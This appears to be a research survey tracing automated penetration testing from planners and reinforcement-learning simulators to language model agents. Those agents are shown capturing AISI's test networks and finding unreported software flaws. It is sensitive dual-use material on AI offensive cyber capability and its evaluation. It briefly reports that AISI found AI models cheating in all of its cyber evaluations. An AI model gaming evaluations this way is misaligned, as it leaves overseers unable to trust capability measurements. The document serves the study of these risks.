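After two minutes of training, all three found nearly optimal attacks on three different networks of 16 machines. The two targets were worth 20 together, so the best possible score was 17, and each version's best attack scored at least 15. The neural network version reached both targets in every test. But an agent acting at random, given up to 500 actions, reached them in 40% to 97% of its tests, depending on the network. Reaching the targets was therefore fairly easy, and the agents mainly learned to do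 it in few steps.

All three versions did well on networks of up to 18 machines, but the neural network and the second table version declined rapidly on larger ones. The first table version held up to 33 machines (the thesis's discussion says 38), but at 43 it did worse than random. Schwartz also kept the network at 18 machines and raised the number of exploitable services from one to 51. This barely affected the first table version, but the neural network did little better than random. Training lasted only two minutes on a laptop, and Schwartz expected more training to help, so these sizes are not firm limits.

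### CyberBattleSim and CybORG

Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, a simulator in which an agent starts with control of one machine and tries to capture others without knowing the network's layout in advance. It can attack the machine it is on, attack another machine, or connect to one, for example with a stolen password. In a toy network, the best attack took about 20 actions. Human players needed about 50 on their first attempt, and a random agent needed about 500. Some learning agents reached the human level with practice, while others still performed poorly after 50 attacks.

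Some agents stayed in simulators partly because their builders wanted them to. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim has no network traffic and runs no exploit code. Each vulnerability is an entry with a condition, a probability of success and an outcome, such as a leaked password. A built-in defender detects and wipes captured machines with preset probabilities, but *The MAL Simulator* (2026) notes that the original version had no interface for a defender agent. Microsoft called the simulation simplistic but considered this an advantage, because its abstraction "prohibits direct application to real-world systems" and so made misuse less likely.

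CybORG, another simulator from 2021, includes both an attacker and a defender, which take turns. The version in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents a manufacturing plant with 12 computers in three sections, plus the defender's own machine. The CAGE challenges, an international competition for automated defenders, run on CybORG. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review, says that CybORG was designed for training defenders and comes with ready-made attackers. The competition results are therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker can learn to break in.

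*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CybORG also gives defenders a narrower range of actions than human defenders have. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) still calls it the standard benchmark for autonomous cyber agents and uses the fourth CAGE challenge for its own tests.

CybORG's developers planned an emulator, a matching network of virtual machines for checking agents trained in the simulator. *CyGIL* (2021) described it as still in testing. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) reports that the developers never published the emulator and confirmed by email that they had stopped working on it. Without it, other researchers could not repeat the check.

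### Many actions and few rewards

The number of actions grows with both the number of hosts and the number of exploits. In Simon and colleagues' simulator it is:

actions = hosts × (scans + operating systems × (vulnerable services + vulnerable processes))

With four kinds of scan, two operating systems, three services and three processes, each host adds 4 + 2 × (3 + 3) = 16 actions, so a network of 16 hosts has 256 actions and one of 40 hosts has 640. This set of exploits is tiny compared with Core Security's tool, which had almost 300 that worked between machines. With those, a network of 40 hosts would have about 12,000 actions before counting scans.

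A planner can discard exploits whose preconditions don't hold, but a learning agent has no list of preconditions, so it has to try actions repeatedly to learn which are useful. Simon and colleagues reduce the number of wasted attempts by blocking some impossible actions, such as attacks on hosts the agent has not discovered or cannot reach. This makes training practical, but it gives the agent part of the action model that learning was supposed to replace.

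Microsoft also found that the number of possible actions was a particular challenge compared with video games or robot control. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) reports that most agents become unstable with so many states and actions. It concludes that these agents cannot perform a complete penetration test because their training uses small networks and short action lists.

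Rare rewards make the problem worse, because an agent learns little about a route until it has reached something valuable. One test network with 192 actions could be solved in seven steps. The chance that seven random choices would match one particular seven-step attack is 1 in 192⁷, or about 1 in 10¹⁶, although an agent's real odds are better because it gets many more than seven choices and can often take steps in a different order. *GAIL-PT* (2022) warns that learning can become unstable when rewards are sparse.

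Designers can add small rewards for intermediate steps. In Simon and colleagues' simulator, the agent gains 50 points for capturing a sensitive host and 1 for discovering any host, and it loses 1 for a scan and 3 for an exploit. The discovery reward lets the agent start learning before its first capture, and the larger penalty for exploits discourages it from skipping the scans.

### Learning one network by heart

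Researchers commonly trained an agent on one fixed network and measured how quickly it learned the best attack on that same network. Janisch and colleagues criticised this practice because intruders face networks they have never seen. In the example network, an agent could learn to attack B before C only because that order had always worked. If the administrator moved the password from B to another computer, what the agent had learned would be useless.

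Part of the reason is the design of the neural network. A common design takes a list of hosts and has separate weights for each position in the list, so what it learns about the third host does not carry over to the seventh. Janisch and colleagues compared this design with one that applies the same calculation to every host. Their alternative can handle any number of hosts and had 4,684 parameters, compared with a limit of 30 hosts and 77,294 parameters for the common design.

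They trained both designs on small networks and tested them on larger ones with different layouts, and vice versa. The two designs performed similarly on the networks they had trained on, but the alternative did better on the new ones in both experiments. Microsoft had also moved an agent from a network of size 4 to one of size 10, where it still performed well, although the two networks shared a structure.

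*Mind the Gap* (2024) says that even research in more realistic settings often used fixed scenarios, so a slight change to the scenario meant retraining the agent.

### What happened on real machines

The reality gap is the loss of performance when an agent moves from a simulator to real machines. Janisch and colleagues built NASimEmu to check for it. They revised the NASim simulator and connected it to virtual machines with real operating systems and software, so that the same agent could act in both the simulator and the virtual machines.

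In the one transfer they reported in detail, an agent trained only in the simulator attacked a network of ten virtual machines, counting the router and the attacker's own machine, and recovered a protected file within 17 steps. The agent had trained on simulated networks of the same type, so the trial tested the simulator's realism more than the agent's ability to handle a new type of network.

Real connections were sometimes unreliable, and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason. The simulator had assumed that an exploit always works if the matching service is running. The agent had no memory, and a failed action didn't change its information about the network, so it usually tried the same action again. This helped because the failures were temporary. On a patched machine, though, it could keep repeating an exploit that would never work. Hoffmann had identified this flaw in planners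 that treat every failure as bad luck.

NASimEmu also did not model stolen passwords. Its agents could have captured A and B in the example network, but could not have used the password on B to log in to C.

Nguyen (2024), in *Realistic Pentesting Training Framework for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the gap more systematically. The thesis describes PenGym, which rebuilds NASim's networks from virtual machines and carries out each action with real tools. Nguyen trained agents in the original NASim and in a corrected version, then counted the steps they needed to reach their targets:

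| Network | Original NASim: in the simulator | Original NASim: on virtual machines | Corrected NASim: in the simulator | Corrected NASim: on virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hosts | 6.6 | 7 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 8 hosts | 21.2 | 213.8 | 15.2 | 14.8 |
| 16 hosts | 24.6 | 2,000 (the limit, without success) | 26 | 24.2 |

A fuller test on the 16-host network used two versions of Q-learning. Agents trained in the original simulator succeeded in all ten attempts there. On the virtual machines, one version averaged 0.2 successes in ten attempts and the other had none. Agents trained in the corrected simulator succeeded in all ten attempts both in the simulator and on the virtual machines.

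The cause was three errors in NASim's rules. Exploits from the internet could pass through firewalls that should have stopped them, scans could detect services behind a firewall, and a machine could launch a remote exploit against itself. The agents had learned routes that depended on these errors. On a three-host network the errors made almost no difference, so a test at that size would have made the simulator look accurate.

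These results can support arguments both for and against simulators. Agents failed almost completely because of a few wrong rules in a simulator that researchers had used for years. But correcting the rules closed nearly all of the gap, which suggests that a simulator need not copy every detail of a real computer. However, Nguyen tested the agents under easy conditions. They attacked the same network they had practised on, all the machines ran Linux, and for the comparison Nguyen set every simulated exploit to succeed almost every time.

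Training directly on the virtual machines gave slightly better results than training in the corrected simulator. With one of the two methods, attacks took 22.9 steps on average instead of 30.9. Direct training also took only about 1.2 times as long, but Nguyen had optimised it to save time. The 300 practice attacks took about 55 seconds each, while a test attack of 23 steps took nearly six minutes, which suggests that the training avoided rerunning most actions. That would be much harder if the practice network kept changing, so the short training time doesn't necessarily contradict Schwartz's case for simulation.

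### Have better simulators closed the gap?

Researchers have worked on several of these problems since 2023. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes how to generate a simulator automatically from a network of virtual machines, so that people do not have to write all the rules by hand. Agents trained in the corrected NASim can move to virtual machines with little loss of performance, and agents that use Janisch and colleagues' design can apply some of what they learn to other networks.

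Simon and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence on unfamiliar networks. Their simulator runs on graphics processors, up to 80 times faster than NASim, and generates new networks automatically. They trained agents on networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts. At 40 hosts, after a billion practice steps, agents trained with one standard learning method solved about 37% of the test networks, and agents trained with another solved about 15%. Simon and colleagues say neither result amounts to a meaningful policy. A billion steps taken one after another would take about eight years on virtual machines, at the four scans a second that Schwartz measured.

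The choice of practice networks had a large effect on how many test networks agents could solve. The simplest method generates a random network for every attack. Agents with memory that trained this way on networks with many connections, and therefore many reachable hosts, solved only about 19% of test networks with 26 hosts. Agents solved more than 90% when trained with other methods, which return them to networks where they still have the most to learn. After similarly difficult training, agents using the best of these methods solved about 72% of networks with 40 hosts.

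Agents did better still when they practised on networks with few connections, even if the test networks had many. Simon and colleagues think this is because the agents encountered short attacks first and built up to longer ones. The poor results at 40 hosts were therefore partly due to how the agents were trained, and better training methods may well work on larger networks.

These networks are still far smaller than the ones MulVAL and Core's planner handled. Those programs started with a full description of the network, while Simon and colleagues' agents had to discover it, so the comparison shows how much harder the task is without that information.

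The evidence that the gap has narrowed also comes in separate pieces:

| Study | Real software on virtual machines | New networks in the test | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janisch and colleagues, transfer trial | Yes | A new example of a familiar type | 10 machines |
| Nguyen | Yes | No | 16 hosts |
| Simon and colleagues | No | Yes | 40 hosts |

None of these tests combined real software with an unfamiliar type of network, and none included a defender who responded to the attack. Simon and colleagues leave open whether their agents would work on virtual machines or in a real organisation's network. Researchers also still choose simulation for its speed. Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame*, a newer training environment, uses a simulation instead of virtual machines so that agents can take millions of steps in a fraction of the time. The 2025 survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning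 in Cybersecurity* reports that NASimEmu's virtual machines take considerable resources and effort to set up and maintain.

Expanding what an agent can do takes more work. To add an exploit to NASimEmu, somebody has to install the vulnerable software, write a way to detect it, connect the agent's action to a tool that performs the exploit, and convert the tool's output into the fixed format that the agent reads. NASimEmu had five exploitable services when Janisch and colleagues described it. On real machines each new exploit needed its own code, although Schwartz had hoped that people would only need to add exploits to a list. An agent also could not use a response unless somebody had written a converter for it.

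## Which old obstacles have language model agents removed?

The best evidence comes from AISI's cyber ranges, where an agent must find and carry out a whole attack on working machines. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 hosts. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts. The model completed the attack in three of them and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

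A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial equipment, and the earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. The research group Epoch AI also describes the later version as much stronger.

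AISI had planted a chain of weaknesses in both ranges, which guaranteed a route to the target. Zero Energy, the harder range whose results AISI published in December 2026, had no planted route. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended defensive practices. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

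The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists from AISI's technical report:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The machines ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an attack.
- AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the test setup, and the systems lacked the most recent security updates.
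- The network was small and had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old, forgotten systems that most organisations accumulate.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first capturing any of the outward-facing machines.

The router error matters most for a comparison with older systems. An equivalent error in the example network of machines A, B and C would let the attacker reach B and C from the internet without capturing A. The runs therefore show what the models could do with access to the inside of a network, but give little evidence of how they would have got in.

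Cheating is another, more general reason for caution about such scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached its goal as well as whether it did.

Even so, no planner or reinforcement learning agent in the earlier research came close to these results. Five obstacles limited those systems, and language model agents have overcome some of them more fully than others.

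### Hand-written action models

A planner could use only the attack steps that people had described in its action model.

Language model agents do not need these descriptions. On Zero Energy, the models received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. To reach it, they drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. Zorz quotes AISI's finding that the models tested hypotheses by experiment and "built or repaired their own tools". AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

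Models had much of the necessary knowledge several years before they could use it in a complete attack. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice targets, divided into 182 sub-tasks. The models were good at using standard tools, interpreting the output and suggesting what to do next. GPT-4 could also point out flaws in source code. But the models could not act, so a human expert carried out each instruction exactly as given, even when it was clearly wrong, and reported the result.

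As a test went on, the models also forgot earlier discoveries and gave too much weight to whatever had come up last. Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT, a system around the models, to reduce this problem. It solved 4 of 10 live practice challenges for a total of $131.50, and came 24th among 248 teams in a hacking competition. By then, remembering what had happened and acting on it had replaced the action model as the main obstacle.

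People still write action models, but they now use them to score agents in tests. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, built one such test for multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes attack trees that record each step's preconditions and dependencies, so that evaluators can see how far an agent has got. AISI's list of 32 steps for The Last Ones serves the same purpose, and the agent sees neither the trees nor the list.

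This obstacle is therefore gone for attackers, but a defender who replaces an attack graph with an agent loses a guarantee. Sheyner and colleagues had proved that their graph contained every attack allowed by their model of the network, so an empty graph meant that the model allowed no attack. An agent's failure does not prove that no attack is possible. If Zero Energy had been a real company that tested itself only with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have seen every attack fail on a network that GPT-6 Astra later captured in every completed run.

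### Knowing the network in advance

Most older planners started with at least a map of the network. CALDERA found machines and accounts during the attack but relied on a built-in description of how Windows networks are organised.

In The Last Ones, the agent starts without credentials and, according to the news site The Decoder, has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move through four subnets. In Zero Energy, the models likewise started with a network connection but no account. Both are examples of what CALDERA's developers called unbounded uncertainty, in which an attacker can't list the possibilities beforehand. A language model agent doesn't need that list, because when it comes across an unexpected account or machine, it reads what the tools report and decides what to do.

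Language model agents that gather information about a network themselves have reached targets in networks where a classical planner could not have started planning. This supports Al-Sinani and Mitchell's claim that older methods assumed too much knowledge of the target.

Language model agents do not always find every way into a system. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of test networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, showed that leading systems could exploit real web vulnerabilities and make progress through company-like networks. But they missed hidden parts of a system that were open to attack, and their results varied greatly between runs. This was in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. The 23 successes in 23 completed runs on Zero Energy suggest that reliability has improved since, though a range where several routes may work could also be easier than one where the agent has to find a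 particular hidden entrance.

The size of the network is a bigger gap in the evidence. The Last Ones has about 20 hosts, and Zero Energy is also small. Older programs handled hundreds or thousands of machines, but their task was easier because they had the network's description from the start. AISI's ranges are too small to show whether an agent could keep track of a network that large while discovering it. The amount of information to collect and remember might stop it, though the attack graph research suggests that the number of routes would not.

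The agents also had help getting into the networks. AISI's first two ranges assume that the attacker already has access to the network, as CALDERA did, and on Zero Energy the router error gave the agents access to the internal network. Evidence about breaking in from outside therefore has to come from tests of individual programs.

### A fixed list of known exploits

The older planners relied on people to find flaws and write exploits for them. The systems in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge did find new flaws, but only in programs that the organisers had written for the contest.

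Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on ordinary software and hardware. Its FrontierCyber tests use current commercial and open-source products, and each challenge sets a goal without a planted flaw or a known way to reach it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
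| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

The difficulty ratings are rough predictions, since both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. The total of 86 is not a count of new flaws, because an agent could solve some challenges by exploiting a flaw that was already public. But GPT-6 Astra did find several previously unreported flaws, including ones in a widely used database system, a common web browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular is reporting them to the makers. Irregular had disabled one layer of protection in the browser test, so that flaw alone would not have given an attacker control of an ordinary browser.

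An agent therefore no longer depends on a list that someone else compiled. In the example network, machine C had no known flaw, so every older planner had to treat it as closed to a direct attack. An agent like GPT-6 Astra might skip the detour through B by looking for an unknown flaw in C's database software, but it might not find one. Most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, and Irregular reports no successful attack against a fully hardened target.

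That last finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating of the two Astra models. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can develop working exploits for new flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating. The two findings can both be right if Zero Energy counts towards the second condition, because a well-defended network may contain an attack route even when its individual products are difficult to break. The word "hardened" may also refer to different levels of protection in the two findings.

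The obstacle is much smaller now, but it remains. In 2010, the list of exploits grew when a company wrote a new one. Now an agent can sometimes add to the list during an attack, but nobody can predict whether it will do so on a given target.

### Policies tied to the training network

Reinforcement learning agents usually trained in a simulator on one computer network or one family of networks, and mistakes in the simulator's rules could make them fail on real machines.

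AISI built the Zero Energy range from scratch. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the models succeeded the first time AISI tested them, and that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models had not practised on the network or on a simulation of it. They worked directly on real operating systems and software, so they could not have learned a simulator's mistakes.

Agents have also coped with industrial systems, a very different kind of target. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on unfamiliar industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and changed their approach when something blocked them. In one case, they went from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial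 control network in just over 16 minutes. None of the reinforcement learning studies had combined real equipment with an unfamiliar type of network. The firm designed both the laboratory and the scenarios, so independent replication would strengthen the result.

Knowledge from training text transfers so well partly because networks are less varied than they seem. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites industry estimates that more than 90% of the world's thousand largest companies manage their accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory. Human testers can therefore recognise a problem from a previous job and apply the same solution. They also report that practice on artificial puzzles helps them with real systems.

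The training data of language models describes many such networks, which gives the models something like the varied training that Simon and colleagues had to generate by computer. Zero Energy, which contains three separate Active Directory environments, is of the same common type. The models clearly no longer depend on a single training network, but the ranges do not show how well they would do on a network unlike anything in the public record. Booz Allen's industrial systems come closest to testing this.

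### Missing common sense

The POMDP researchers had no reliable source for the attacker's initial belief, so they asked experts how likely a given program was to be present.

A language model has some of this background knowledge from its training, and the Zero Energy runs suggest that it can use that knowledge. A POMDP attacker had to decide at each point whether to gather more information or act. Forming and testing a hypothesis is a way to make that decision without writing down any numbers. AISI also found that the models "combined what they learned across systems". The divided POMDP method could not do this because it solved each machine separately.

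This evidence is indirect, though, because none of these tests had a model estimate how likely each possibility was and then checked the estimates. Mistakes also had few consequences. AISI notes that models on The Last Ones faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. As in the POMDP example, an attacker that can fail many times without serious consequences needs much less judgement.

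GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A run that long can include many failed attempts. But persistence can't fully explain the newer models' success, because GPT-5.6 Sol also faced a network with nobody responding and never got through. The results don't show how much of that success came from better guesses and how much from better use of failed attempts.

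Hoffmann's examples, guessing passwords and deceiving staff, mostly required common sense about people. Zero Energy had no real users, so it could not test that kind of common sense.

Across the five obstacles, the position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Obstacle | How older tools coped | Main evidence about agents | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written action models | People described each attack step | Models solved Zero Energy with only an objective | Removed for attackers |
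| Knowing the network in advance | The owner supplied a description, or CALDERA explored within a built-in model | Models explored both The Last Ones and Zero Energy without starting credentials | Removed on small networks, untested on large ones |
| A fixed list of exploits | People found the flaws and wrote the exploits | GPT-6 Astra found unreported flaws in ordinary products, but solved no Elite challenge | Reduced |
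| Policies tied to the training network | Researchers retrained agents or generated more practice networks | Models succeeded on a new range and on unfamiliar industrial systems | Removed for common types of network |
| Missing common sense | Experts estimated probabilities, or planners did without them | Models tested hypotheses and applied lessons from one system to another | Reduced for technical judgement, untested for judgement about people |

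### Stronger models, better tools or larger budgets?

An agent consists of a model, the software around it and a budget of time and tokens. If most of the improvement came from the software or the budget, older models could have achieved the same results with better software or a larger budget.

The comparisons between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors are evidence against this. On Irregular's 226 challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many as Sol, and on the company's ten multi-stage attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Sol was itself a capable model that nearly completed The Last Ones, as The Decoder reports, but it solved Zero Energy in none of its runs. AISI runs the models with simple software, which it says understates what they can do, so elaborate engineering does not explain the models' performance on The Last Ones. Wang and colleagues similarly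 found in 2025 that Claude Code outperformed all the specialised penetration testing systems in their comparison.

Software made more difference to weaker models. PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone and 228.6% more than GPT-3.5 alone. If both figures refer to the same version of PentestGPT, GPT-4 alone completed about twice as many sub-tasks as GPT-3.5 (3.286 ÷ 1.586 ≈ 2.07), so moving to the better model helped more than adding the software, although both helped a great deal.

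A later project came to a similar view. Its blog on netidee says that the design of the software matters as much as the model, but also that the most striking result was how much better reasoning models performed. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The two statements are somewhat at odds, and the test results better support the second.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Booz Allen, which tested 18 American and Chinese models on a full intrusion without supporting software. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that adding inexpensive software erased the differences between models. If that holds up elsewhere, a weaker model with good software can overcome an obstacle soon after the strongest model does. Tests of models on their own would then be a poor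 guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do with a weaker one.

Token budgets also affect results, and the effect depends on the model. According to The Decoder, no model that AISI tested could solve The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's usual limit for its shorter tasks is 2.5 million, so a test with that limit would have recorded a failure for every model. AISI has since found that evaluations with fixed budgets can systematically understate what agents can do.

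Until recently, however, a larger budget seldom changed the result. AISI explains that many models soon stopped making progress because they struggled to keep track of where they were, recover from failures and plan far ahead, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. On average, such a run got the model halfway. On Zero Energy, the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model's better results did not come from spending more.

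These attacks therefore needed larger budgets, but the larger budgets helped only once models could work productively for long enough to use them. Most of the improvement came from the models themselves. AISI also thinks that better software, larger budgets or a human guide could raise the scores further, so the results on Zero Energy are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

### Hoffmann's judgement eleven years later

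In 2015, Hoffmann wrote that realistically simulating a human hacker is arguably "AI-complete". Taken literally, the claim remains untested, because nobody has checked whether the agents on these ranges behave as human hackers would, and the ranges have no employees to deceive.

The claim that hacking is as hard as AI in general also implied that a specialised program won't get far by itself, and that automated intruders should improve as AI improves at everything else. This has held up well, as the two models that solved Zero Energy are general-purpose language models. Two decades of research on faster planners and better simulators produced useful tools for defenders, but the missing background knowledge came from training on enormous amounts of text.

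Models' cyber and software engineering skills have also improved at similar rates, as one would expect if both depend on the same underlying ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Results from the research organisation METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software engineering in general over the same period. This evidence is limited because many security tasks are programming tasks, and AISI fitted its trend to only a small number of models.

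The "AI-complete" judgement looks too strong in suggesting that an automated intruder would have to wait until AI could do almost anything a person can. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, although it failed in most of its attempts and could not yet complete Cooling Tower. Less than general intelligence might be enough because, according to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, much of a tester's work is recognising familiar problems in similar networks.

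Working directly with language models did not make it much easier to predict how soon penetration testing could be fully automated. Deng and colleagues had seen GPT-4 suggest sensible attack steps and then lose track of earlier findings. In August 2024 they wrote that a fully automated system "remains out of reach" because it would need a deep understanding of vulnerabilities and a strategic plan. A model finished The Last Ones 20 months later.

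## Do language model agents still struggle with planning?

The older planners kept an explicit record of everything the attacker had gained and compared the value of different routes. The POMDP version could also calculate when to give up. A language model agent has to do all of this while reading and writing text. In the example network, an attack graph program keeps "has the password" as a stored fact, while an agent has the password somewhere in the text of its session and may have to recognise hours later that machine C will accept it.

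Agents did these jobs badly in 2024 and 2025. The strongest models now finish long attacks on test networks without a separate planner, so researchers disagree about whether explicit planning still helps and, if it does, how long it will continue to help.

### Failures that better tools did not fix

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of why agents fail. Four of the researchers also worked on PentestGPT. The team listed 28 candidate systems, found that ten met its criteria, and ran five of those. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and covered 104 web challenges, 13 practice machines, and GOAD, a practice company network with five Windows hosts.

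The team then read the records of 200 failed attempts, 40 from each system. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, used a tool incorrectly or misread its output. Engineering can fix such failures. When the team gave PentestGPT better documentation for its tools, the share of web challenges it solved with GPT-4o rose from 27% to 38%. In the other 58%, the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but still lost its way:

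| What went wrong | Share of failures | What older planners did instead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lost information it had found earlier | 18% | Kept every fact in the state or the belief |
| It committed to one route too early | 16% | Compared routes before choosing one |
| It kept gathering information and never attacked | 12% | Weighed the value of another scan against its cost (POMDPs) |
| It completed single steps but did not connect them | 12% | Linked steps through preconditions and effects |

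Planning failures were more common in longer attacks. Better tools resolved 68% of the failures on web challenges, most of which took one to three steps. On GOAD, where an attack took five to ten steps, 79% of the failures remained even with better tools.

Deng and colleagues think these planning failures all happen because agents can't judge how hard a task is while they are working on it. For example, they can't tell whether a route needs 3 more steps or 30. The POMDP attacker used this kind of judgement to decide whether to give up. In the earlier example, success earns 100 and each attempt subtracts 10, so a route that is certain to work gains 100 − 3 × 10 = 70 if it takes 3 steps and loses 200 if it takes 30. An agent that can't tell these two routes apart has no good basis for deciding whether to continue.

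On one practice machine, PentestGPT obtained some scrambled passwords and made 47 failed attempts to crack them. It never considered another way in that did not require cracking them. The team's new system, PentestGPT v2, estimates the difficulty of each route during the attack. It stopped trying to crack the passwords and found the other way in.

Deng and colleagues report that adding difficulty estimates reduced the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27% and left the rate of tool failures unchanged. If both percentages are shares of the original number of failures, about 31 of every 100 failures disappeared. These figures appear only in the paper's introduction, without the counts behind them, and the researchers were testing their own system.

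PentestGPT v2 failed on another machine because it gave up too soon. The only way in was through an unusual program with no public documentation. The agent found the program, failed three times and abandoned it. Repeated failure can mean that a route is impossible or just that it is unfamiliar, and the agent could not tell which from its estimates. The POMDP had a similar weakness, because an inaccurate initial belief could make it give up at the wrong time.

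The team also tested how well GPT-4o could estimate the number of steps remaining, using 50 recorded attempts on a separate copy of GOAD. Its estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, a large error when attacks take five to ten steps. It ranked positions by difficulty fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. An agent can choose between two routes if it knows which is shorter, but it also needs to know roughly how long they are to decide whether either is worth the effort.

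### Choosing the next step

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent* sorted failures after the fact. *PentestEval*, a benchmark from December 2025 (Yang, Cheng and colleagues), tested each stage of an attack separately. Security experts built 12 vulnerable web systems and wrote reference answers for every stage. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, then attempted each stage, starting from the experts' answer to the previous one. Four of the benchmark's authors also worked on the 28-system analysis, so the two studies are not fully independent.

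| Stage | Average score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible weaknesses | 0.29 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Discarding those that don't apply | 0.55 | Overlap with the experts' shorter list |
| Choosing what to attack next | 0.25 | Agreement with the experts' ranking (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation) |
| Writing an exploit | 0.26 | Share of exploits that had the intended effect |
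| Correcting a faulty exploit | 0.60 | Share of faulty exploits that ran after correction |

Because the stages use different measures, the scores do not show which stage was hardest. The models' reasoning is more informative, because it shows that they tended to judge each weakness separately and overlook that one attack can make another possible. In the example network, a model making this mistake might rank an attack on C first without noticing that it requires the password from B. An action model records such dependencies as preconditions.

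To measure how much each stage mattered, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o through all of them in sequence and then replaced some of its answers with the experts':

- With no help, it completed the attack in 31% of runs.
- With the experts' list of weaknesses, it succeeded in 50%.
- With their shorter list as well, it succeeded in 53%.
- With their choices of what to attack as well, it succeeded in 67%.

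Finding weaknesses therefore seems to have limited GPT-4o about as much as choosing between them did. The exact gains are uncertain because the paper's counts of full and partial successes imply slightly higher success rates for all three assisted versions than it reports. Even with all this help, a third of the runs failed because GPT-4o still had to write working exploits.

These scores are weak evidence about current models, because all nine models tested are older than the ones that completed whole attacks on AISI's ranges. The benchmark results also hint at why newer models do better. When the researchers asked models to reason step by step before ranking the weaknesses, GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts barely changed, from 0.07 to 0.10. Claude 3.7 improved from 0.28 to 0.48, and DeepSeek-R1 from 0.32 to 0.55. GPT-4o did slightly worse, but some of the stronger models could already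 plan much better when they reasoned first.

### Adding a classical planner

In December 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether a classical planner could help with these problems. Their system, CheckMate, combines the planner with language model agents. They compared it on 120 vulnerable applications with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, the strongest existing system they had found. They report that CheckMate improved success rates by over 20%, and that 88% of its attempts gained interactive control of the target.

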